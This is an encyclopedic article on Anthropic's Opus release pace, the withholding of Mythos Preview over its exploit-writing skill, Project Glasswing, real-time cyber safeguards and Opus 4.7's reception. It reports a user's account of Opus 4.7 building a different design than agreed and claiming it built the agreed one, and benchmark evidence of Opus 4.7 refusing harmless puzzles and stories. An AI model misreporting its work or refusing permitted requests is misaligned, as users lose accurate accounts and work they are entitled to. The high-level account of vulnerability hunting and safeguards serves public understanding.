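# Anthropic's 41-day Opus release cycle and the promised access to Mythos-class models

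## Anthropic's model tiers and the intervals between Opus releases

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, released Claude Opus 4.8, six weeks after Claude Opus 4.7. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to bring "Mythos-class models" to all its customers "in the coming weeks". These models were stronger, and only a small number of organisations could use them at the time. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported both the release and the planned access, and described Opus 4.8 as an upgrade that "still isn't Mythos".

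### Tiers, prices and availability

Claude models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic sells them in several tiers. Haiku is the fastest and cheapest, and Sonnet is in between Haiku and Opus. Until June 2026, Opus was the most capable tier that any customer could buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on a podcast in November 2024 that the names follow a poetry theme.

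Mythos-class is Anthropic's model tier above Opus. Its first model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because it judged that a model this capable needed stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking. The new tier changed how Anthropic describes Opus. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's product page, still describes Opus 4.6 as "our most capable model to date" in its February entry, but describes Opus 4.8 as "our most capable generally available model".

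Any customer can get a generally available model by signing up, though they may have to pay for it, as users did for Opus 4.1. Mythos Preview was a "research preview". In late May 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview*, a guide for developers, said that access to it was by invitation only and that customers could not sign up for it themselves.

Developers who build on Claude pay by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one. In late May 2026 a million tokens of input cost $1 on Haiku 4.5, $3 on Sonnet 4.6 and $5 on Opus 4.8, and output cost five times as much in each case. Opus had once been far dearer. Opus 4 and 4.1 cost $15 for input and $75 for output, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced the cut to $5 and $25, a price that the next three Opus models kept. (By December 2026 Anthropic charged $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and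 $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, a Mythos-class model.)

The cost of processing a text depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens, which varies with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, and Anthropic warned at its release that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the kind of content. According to the developer guide, a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on Opus 4.6 and about 555,000 on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. At those rates, a 750,000-word text cost $5 to feed into Opus 4.6 and about $6.76 to feed into Opus 4.7, even though the price per token was unchanged. The number of words per token stayed the same between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so the claim of an unchanged price was more accurate for 4.8.

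Anthropic also publishes a system card with each major release, which reports how the model did in tests of its capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated the day of the release and runs to more than 240 pages. The topics tested include whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, how it handles harmful requests, and how honestly it reports on its own work. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute contributed some. Overall, Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 in nearly all capability tests but remained weaker than Mythos Preview, by a wide margin in cybersecurity. A model can have a system card without being generally available. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when it had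 no plan to offer that model to everyone.

### What a version number reveals

A number such as 4.8 identifies a model exactly but gives very little information about how Anthropic made it. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID (for example, claude-opus-4-8) refers to one fixed snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing ID and releases any update under a new one. The software around the model can still change, including the safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

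Under this policy, Anthropic has to issue a new model ID whenever it gives customers improved weights. A company that updated its models without changing their IDs could make the same progress with fewer launches, so differences in release pace between companies partly reflect how they label updates.

The size of the step in version number is also a poor guide to how much a model changed. Anthropic released no Opus versions between 4.1 and 4.5, and steps of 0.1 have brought changes of different sizes. Opus 4.1 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software engineering tasks, from 72.5% to 74.5%, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1*, thought the small increment reflected the gain accurately. Opus 4.7 was also a step of 0.1, but it brought the new tokenizer, more recent training data and what Anthropic called a "notable improvement"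 in advanced software engineering. Anthropic described the improvement in Opus 4.8 as "modest but tangible", which Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found refreshingly honest for an AI lab. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* also reports a modest gain, from 157 for Opus 4.7 to 160 for Opus 4.8, on the research group's capability score, which combines many benchmarks.

The system card's account of training does not show whether Anthropic built Opus 4.8 from scratch or gave Opus 4.7 more training. It lists broad kinds of data (public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models) and mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. It gives no model size, computing budget or training dates.

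The best clue to how the Opus models are related is the training data cut-off, the latest date from which a model's training data comes. Opus models share cut-offs in pairs: March 2025 for Opus 4 and 4.1, August 2025 for 4.5 and 4.6, and January 2026 for 4.7 and 4.8. This pattern suggests that the second model of each pair may be a further-trained version of the first, but it would also fit two separate training runs on data collected up to the same date.

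### The Opus releases from May 2025 to May 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) gives the release date for Opus 4, and the Opus product page gives the dates for the other five Opus releases. *Release notes*, a dated log that begins in August 2025, agrees with the product page on all five.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous Opus | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Training data cut-off |
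|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | $15 / $75 | March 2025 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | $15 / $75 | March 2025 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | $5 / $25 | August 2025 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | $5 / $25 | August 2025 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | $5 / $25 | January 2026 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | $5 / $25 | January 2026 |

The four intervals before Opus 4.8 average 82 days, but one long gap raises that average considerably. The other three all fall between 70 and 75 days, so "about ten weeks" is a fairer description of the usual wait. Releases hardly sped up before Opus 4.8, which came after six weeks.

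In *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), Anthropic said it planned "substantially larger improvements to our models in the coming weeks". It used the phrase "in the coming weeks" again the following May, about Mythos-class models. Sonnet 4.5 followed Opus 4.1 after 55 days, and Opus 4.5 ended the long gap between Opus releases after 111. Model IDs before the 4.6 generation include a snapshot date, and the one for Opus 4.5 is 1 November 2025, 23 days before customers could use the model. The lag was eight days for Opus 4 and zero for Opus 4.1, so snapshot dates are not a reliable substitute for release dates. Later IDs carry no date, so the same check is not possible for Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

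The table is also evidence against attributing the six-week interval to the two models' shared training data cut-off. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 also had the same cut-offs as their predecessors, but they came out 75 and 73 days after them. Opus 4.7, which had newer data and a new tokenizer, came out 70 days after Opus 4.6.

### Forty-one days or forty-two

Much of the press, including TechCrunch, gave the interval as 41 days. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 with new ‘dynamic workflow’ tool* excerpted TechCrunch's report. The releases were 42 days apart, on 16 April and 28 May. Both dates were Thursdays, so the interval must be a multiple of seven days.

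Opus 4.8 came out 42 days after Opus 4.7. TechCrunch's figure of 41 most likely counts only the full days between the two launches, from 17 April to 27 May inclusive. Starting the count on 17 April, the day after Opus 4.7 came out, also gives 41. TechCrunch did not explain its count, so either explanation could be right. Outlets that subtracted one launch date from the other got 42, including the Korean site Inven Global, whose headline, *Amidst Codex's Strong Performance... Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.8*, continues "Just 42 Days Later".

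### The claim of a three-to-seven-month norm

Some of the trade press made a larger error by comparing the 42 days with a normal gap of three to seven months between Anthropic's models. Annemarije de Boer, in *Anthropic Races to Fix Opus 4.7 With Lightning-Fast 4.8 Update*, for example, compared the 41 days with the company's "typical three-to-seven-month release cycles". By that account, Anthropic had cut its usual wait by at least half, and perhaps by four fifths.

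The Opus release dates do not support this. The four earlier intervals were about 2.5, 3.6, 2.4 and 2.3 months. Only the wait for Opus 4.5 exceeded three months, and none was close to seven.

The claim looks like a garbled version of a remark in the TechCrunch report. After calling the new cycle much faster than normal for Anthropic, TechCrunch added in brackets that the most recent Sonnet and Haiku models were "three and seven months old, respectively". This was correct, as Sonnet 4.6 was 100 days old on 28 May and Haiku 4.5 was 225. But these are the ages of two models from different tiers, neither of which had yet been replaced. Someone seems to have joined the ages into a range and mistaken it for the usual interval between releases across the company. No outlet has explained where the range came from, so this is a reconstruction, but coincidence is unlikely because both numbers match.

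The range of four to five months is accurate only for Sonnet, not for Opus or Anthropic's releases in general. Sonnet 4.5 came 130 days after Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 came 141 days after that. These intervals give TechCrunch's comparison some support, since Anthropic was replacing its top public model much faster than its cheaper ones.

Compared with the earlier gaps in the table, the 41-day interval was still unusual. It was 28 days, or 40%, shorter than the previous minimum. Inven Global called it the fastest update cycle for any new Anthropic model, which is correct for successive models within one tier since Opus 4. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 4.8 model, details here* reported that the company was "ramping up" its upgrade cadence, but one short gap after three of similar length is weak evidence for that.

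It was not unusual for Anthropic to launch a model six weeks after the last one. Counting Haiku and Sonnet as well as Opus, the gaps between launches of generally available models from May 2025 onwards were 75, 55, 16, 40, 73, 12, 58 and 42 days, the last being the gap before Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released a model about every seven weeks for a year, and three of the seven earlier gaps were shorter than 42 days. Those three were all between models of different tiers, so the May 2026 launch was the first to follow a model of the same tier so quickly.

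The 42 days between the launches of Opus 4.8 and its predecessor are evidence about when Anthropic chose to release the model, and only weak evidence about how fast the company can build one. De Boer described a "41-day development sprint", but work on a model can begin well before its predecessor goes on sale, and Anthropic has given no start date for Opus 4.8.

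## Why Mythos Preview was withheld in April 2026 and what Opus 4.7 was meant to test

On 7 April 2026, nine days before it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks. *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models can now do both better than all but the most skilled humans. Defenders with early access can use the same skill to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

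Anthropic ruled out general availability for Mythos Preview, but said in the same sentence that its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The decision was therefore narrower than the phrase "too dangerous to release", which several commentators used, suggests. It left open the general release of later models in the same class, so the June release of Fable 5 did not contradict it.

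No formal rule required Anthropic to hold the model back, either. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic was mostly concerned about hacking. It judged that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was quite unsure of this.

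Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model. The public first learned of Mythos when a misconfigured content management system exposed a draft blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of coming models whose attacks would far outpace defenders.

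Project Glasswing began with 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

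### Evidence of the model's hacking ability

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic could describe only a few, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had known.

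One of the flaws it did describe had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the fix in OpenBSD's public code history. The patch dated from late March, and the code around it was indeed 27 years old.

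The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus was widest in writing exploits. Anthropic had both models try to write working attacks using flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs websites' code. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Firefox 148 had already fixed all of these flaws, so the test measured only how well the models could exploit known flaws.

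The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The first, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had taken over the network before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Glasswing's list prices.

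Mythos Preview failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder described as a simulated industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the model and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version solved the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first range in 3 of 10, matching Mythos Preview's original result.

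Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model started with network access, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Mythos Preview on software that hundreds of experts had already examined and attacked for years. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with the model, while earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found; the model's advantage was in speed and cost.

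Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the method. Mozilla ran many copies of the model in parallel and told each to look for a flaw in a particular file and write a test case that triggered it. Requiring a working test case filtered out the plausible but false reports that had made earlier AI audits impractical. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high-severity flaw is not necessarily enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out of it. The model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed off in an earlier redesign, and failed each time.

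The rise from 22 to 271 overstates what the new model contributed. Mozilla credited both the stronger model and its own improved software for directing the model, most of which Mozilla built after the first batch of fixes. Even Opus 4.6 found many more flaws when Mozilla ran it with the new software, but Mozilla gave no count that would allow a direct comparison.

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms and Anthropic then checked 1,752 of those 6,202, with the firms doing most of the checking.

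| Result of the review | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe than the model had rated it | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real flaw | 165 | 9.4% |

Nine in ten of the flaws the model reported were therefore real, but it exaggerated the severity of more than a quarter of its findings. Anthropic projected from these rates that the scan had found nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. The projection assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Glasswing's partners reported more than ten thousand further flaws of this severity in their own software, but outsiders could not check that total because most of the details were still secret.

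### The slow rate of patching

Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. The number was low partly because security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and much of that period remained. Anthropic also thought its count left out some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them.

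The rest of the delay came from a shortage of people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that it is new, write a report and design a fix, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

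Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Anthropic wrote that customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own software. Mozilla's monthly count of Firefox security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and few open-source projects have a staff that large.

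### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

The case for withholding the model rests largely on this backlog. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while most of those flaws were still unpatched. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that anyone with a credit card would have been able to break into essentially all the world's software. He was taking Anthropic's word for this, but reasoned that a false claim would quickly have backfired because the world's biggest technology and security firms were cooperating. The results from AISI and Mozilla have since borne out Anthropic's account.

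Willison also thought the restriction was justified, but remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". Willison cited maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had seen AI-written bug reports go from mostly worthless to often good within months. This improvement makes the danger more credible, but because the reports presumably came from models already on sale, it also suggests that withholding one model could only delay the danger.

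One precedent favours the sceptics. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that the last major language model whose release was delayed over such fears was OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, and that the fears of mass misinformation proved overblown. The article still found Anthropic's case credible. The two cases differ in their evidence, because OpenAI was guessing at how people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed.

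Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, explained the withholding as marketing in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after Fable 5 came out. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* pointed out that limited access can make a product feel more important. Anthropic plainly benefited from the alarm, but this is weak evidence that it raised the alarm for that purpose, because an honest warning about a very capable model would have had much the same effect on investors.

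Marcus's point about the two months is stronger, because a danger that ends so quickly may never have been very great. The length of the delay depends on where the count starts. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the April announcement and 15 weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview. Amodei later put the delay at four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever count is used, the dispute is about how good Anthropic's safeguards were by June, because the company had said from the start that better safeguards would end the restriction.

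R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reported more technical objections from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf pointed out that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate for its cybersecurity tests and had not compared the model with standard tools for analysing code. A tool that finds thousands of real flaws is much less useful if it also reports a large number of false ones. The May review largely answered the first objection, at least for the findings that the model rated most severe. The second still stood, although Anthropic had reported one flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

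R&D World suspected that Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, and a senior employee explained that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". The Claude website had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or down for about 27 hours. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* said a shortage might have slowed the release, but thought safety was the deciding factor.

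A shortage of capacity would explain why Anthropic gave the model to few customers at a high price, but not why it restricted them to security work and gave them as much as $100 million of free usage, when it could have sold the same capacity for any purpose. The credits may have cost Anthropic much less than their face value, and they earned goodwill from some very large customers. Even so, the terms fit a security concern better than a shortage alone, though limited capacity may well have made the decision to withhold the model easier.

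### The plan to test safeguards on Opus 4.7

Anthropic's April announcement also linked Mythos to the Opus releases. The company planned to launch new safeguards with "an upcoming Claude Opus model" so that it could improve them on a model less dangerous than Mythos Preview. If a safeguard failed on Opus, an attacker would gain a weaker tool than Mythos Preview. Anthropic could also learn from ordinary customers' use how often the safeguards missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones.

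Opus 4.7 was the first model to serve this purpose. At its release, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber skills while preserving its other abilities, but it gave no measure of how well this had worked. On CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the personal blog jcmunera, which called the gap intentional. Part of the gap would probably have existed anyway, because Opus 4.7 was generally the weaker model. Opus 4.7 still had considerable cyber skill, scoring higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which got 66.3%.

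The training experiment and the safeguards also bear on the dispute about Anthropic's motives, because a shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain either of them. In the experiment, Anthropic tried to make a product it sold to everyone worse at a task that some customers would pay for. With the safeguards, it refused some of those customers' requests.

The safeguards automatically check requests and block two kinds of activity by default. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the first as work with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Anthropic does not lift this block on request. The second is "dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, which both attackers and defenders do. Security professionals can apply to have this block lifted through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic opened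 with Opus 4.7.

Applying is free, and Anthropic aims to decide within two business days. Approval covers one organisation's account and requires the customer to let Anthropic retain the customer's data. The program's original rules excluded customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. Anthropic warned that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants, and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked.

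In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Graham Helton described hitting such a block in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The error message linked to the application form and suggested switching to Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days later. That delay is a nuisance for a professional, but the check is useful only if it also keeps attackers out, and Helton's case doesn't show whether it does.

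Attackers have less reason to defeat the safeguards on a weaker model, so safeguards that held up in testing on Opus 4.7 might still fail on a Mythos-class model. Anthropic said only that what it learned would help it work towards a broad release. It set no date and no standard that the safeguards had to meet, so in April nobody outside the company could tell whether the test would need one Opus model or several.

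## How users received Opus 4.7

When Opus 4.8 came out in May, the press recalled the "chilly reception" of Opus 4.7. That phrase accurately describes the response on Reddit and X in the days after 16 April, but it is much less accurate for the companies that tested the model in advance. Some of the anger had nothing to do with Opus 4.7, because it had been building for weeks before the model's release.

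### Complaints from before the release

The earlier complaints were about Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, published in Fortune on 14 April, Nolan (2026) reported that many developers and heavy users, most of them using Claude Code, found Claude ignoring instructions, taking poor shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. The best-known complaint was an analysis on GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that between late February and early March, Claude had gone from reading several files before changing code to editing with much less context. Laurenzo linked this to shallower reasoning.

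Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered that Laurenzo was probably misreading part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning but not reduced it. Cherny confirmed that the company had lowered Claude Code's default effort level, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. He said users had complained that Claude was using too many tokens.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was scaling Claude back to control costs or free computing capacity for Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, which on 16 April still described Opus 4.7 as a coming upgrade. Anthropic denied that capacity or Mythos was behind the change. Axios also mentioned a theory that Claude had not declined, and that people had got used to it and begun to notice its flaws.

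A week later, Anthropic confirmed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that much of the decline was real and traced it to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort in Claude Code lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
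| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug came from an attempt to save money on sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. This may explain complaints that the lower default effort setting cannot. For example, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made subscribers reach their usage limits faster, because it stopped Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed.

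Only the third change affected Opus 4.7. Anthropic had noticed that the model was wordy, so it told Claude Code to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but on one test in a later, broader set, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse with the instruction. The instruction was in place for the first four days of Opus 4.7, when the angriest posts appeared, but a 3% drop on one test is too small to explain much of the anger.

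Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's account, concluding that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models had not caused them. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, but the first of the three changes came on 4 March, and this discrepancy remains unexplained. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain itself. Anthropic had announced the lower default in a notice inside Claude Code, but it made no similar announcement about the bug until nearly two weeks after fixing it.

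Something similar had happened the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced a wave of complaints from August 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The company had at first struggled to tell these complaints apart from ordinary grumbling. Users had been right twice that Claude had got worse, but in neither case could they easily tell whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it. The same uncertainty applies to many of the complaints about Opus 4.7.

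### Higher token counts and usage limits

Complaints about the new tokenizer were the easiest to check, because Anthropic had warned at launch that the same text could use up to 1.35 times as many tokens. At $5 per million, 100,000 input tokens cost $0.50. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 135,000 tokens, it costs $0.675, or 35% more. That increase is probably normal for English prose, since the word counts in Anthropic's developer guide give the same ratio.

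Opus 4.7 also tended to produce more output, which costs more than input. Anthropic said the model thinks more at higher effort levels, especially late in long tasks, and customers pay for that thinking as output. At a ratio of 1.35, a customer would break even only if Opus 4.7 did the same job with about 26% less text than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic claimed that the net effect was favourable because Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently at every effort level on an internal coding test, in which the model worked alone from a single prompt. Anthropic warned that the result might not hold for interactive coding, where a person keeps stepping in, and advised customers to measure the difference on their own work.

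Outside evidence on efficiency was mixed. Hex, a data analysis company with early access, found Opus 4.7 at low effort roughly as good as Opus 4.6 at medium effort. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a collection of reactions to the model, includes a result from Håvard Ihle, who runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. On WeirdML, Opus 4.7 without thinking basically matched Opus 4.6 at high effort with a tenth of the tokens. A reader of the same post pointed to Opus 4.7's higher cost on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, where it scored 75.8% at $7.43 a task and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% at $1.52. The reader also said Opus 4.7 was not clearly better than Opus 4.6 after accounting for cost.

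Subscribers pay a flat fee, so they noticed the extra tokens when they hit their usage limits. Some on the Pro plan said they had run out after three questions, according to DigitalToday, a Korean news site. The tokenizer was one cause. Anthropic had also set Claude Code's default effort for Opus 4.7 to "xhigh", a new level above high, and a bug had miscalculated the limits for very long requests. Anthropic fixed the bug and reset everyone's usage count. Cherny announced on X that the company had also raised the limits for all subscribers to make up for the higher token use, but did not say by how much, so subscribers could not tell whether the increase covered the extra tokens.

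### Adaptive thinking

With adaptive thinking, the model adjusts how much it reasons about each request. Opus 4.6 already had this feature, but developers could set a fixed budget of thinking tokens instead. Opus 4.7 removed that option, and in the Claude app, users who switched adaptive thinking off got no thinking at all.

Adaptive thinking drew the strongest objections outside programming. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, found that Opus 4.7 regularly treated analysis, writing and research as low-effort work and gave worse answers than Opus 4.6. He also objected that the app offered no manual override. DigitalToday reported that Cherny rejected the criticism and said adaptive thinking performed better, but Sean Strong, an Anthropic product manager, told Mollick that the company had not yet tuned the feature perfectly in the app and was working on it. Cherny and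 Mollick could both be right, because adaptive thinking may perform better for programming and for the average request even if the app often applied too little thinking to other subjects.

In an informal test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, Opus 4.7 did better through the developer interface (the API) than in the app. Piper gave it about 1,000 words of her unpublished fiction and asked who had written them. Through the API with maximum thinking, the model named her five times out of five, which no earlier model had done even once. In the app it was unreliable, and sometimes got the answer only when she prodded it to think more. Several users in Mowshowitz's collection said the problem eased within days, though Piper still planned to use Opus 4.6 by default.

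Anthropic kept the disputed design in a later model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that thinking is always adaptive and that users cannot turn it off.

### Broken code and changed behaviour

The end of fixed thinking budgets also broke existing software. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud service AWS, requests that set such a budget return a 400 error (invalid request). *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a post on a developer forum, lists two more changes. Opus 4.7 rejected custom values for temperature and two related settings, which control how random the choice of words is, and it hid its reasoning text unless the developer asked for it.

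OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignored the old settings instead of returning an error. Programs that used it kept running, but without controls their developers might have relied on. Anthropic's launch announcement had called Opus 4.7 a "direct upgrade" and highlighted only the two changes that affect token use, leaving the other changes to a migration guide. The fix was probably small for most developers, and they had to make it only once.

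Anthropic did warn users about another change. Opus 4.7 took instructions literally, whereas earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, so prompts written for the older models could produce unexpected results. One user in Mowshowitz's collection at first found the model "too literal", then rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and judged it much better than Opus 4.6 in every respect.

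Other users complained of the opposite, that Opus 4.7 ignored or overrode instructions. One programmer agreed with the model on one of two designs, but it built the other and reported that it had built the first. Users also disagreed about whether it flattered them. Favilli, in *Opus 4.7*, considered its tendency to agree the worst regression, but one user's test of 11 models ranked it the least sycophantic, and many people found it argumentative. Mowshowitz thought the model did better for people who treated it as a colleague and explained why a task mattered. Some of these contradictions could come from differences in prompts and settings, or from the small number of conversations on which most of the verdicts were based.

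The evidence that Opus 4.7 refused too many harmless requests is firmer. Lech Mazur, who runs independent benchmarks, found that it declined more than half of the word puzzles in one test and 13% of the prompts in a short-story test. A bug in the first days inserted misplaced malware warnings, which may have made refusals more common. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's own tests had not shown a problem with excessive refusals. But when Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in May, it reported that the new model refused harmless requests substantially less often than Opus 4.7.

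Mowshowitz liked the model but saw signs that Anthropic had released it for general use too early. Piper suggested that the company first offer new models as test versions and make them the default a couple of weeks later. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic had broadly agreed with a remark that staff wrote the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) under time pressure. The remark came from a review of the section that Anthropic had requested from Mythos Preview.

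### The fall in long-context retrieval

Favilli and others cited a drop in long-context retrieval from 78.3% for Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic published both figures in the Opus 4.7 system card. They come from a version of OpenAI's MRCR test in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight near-identical requests hidden in a conversation, here one million tokens long. At 256,000 tokens the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2%, so the drop also occurred at less extreme lengths.

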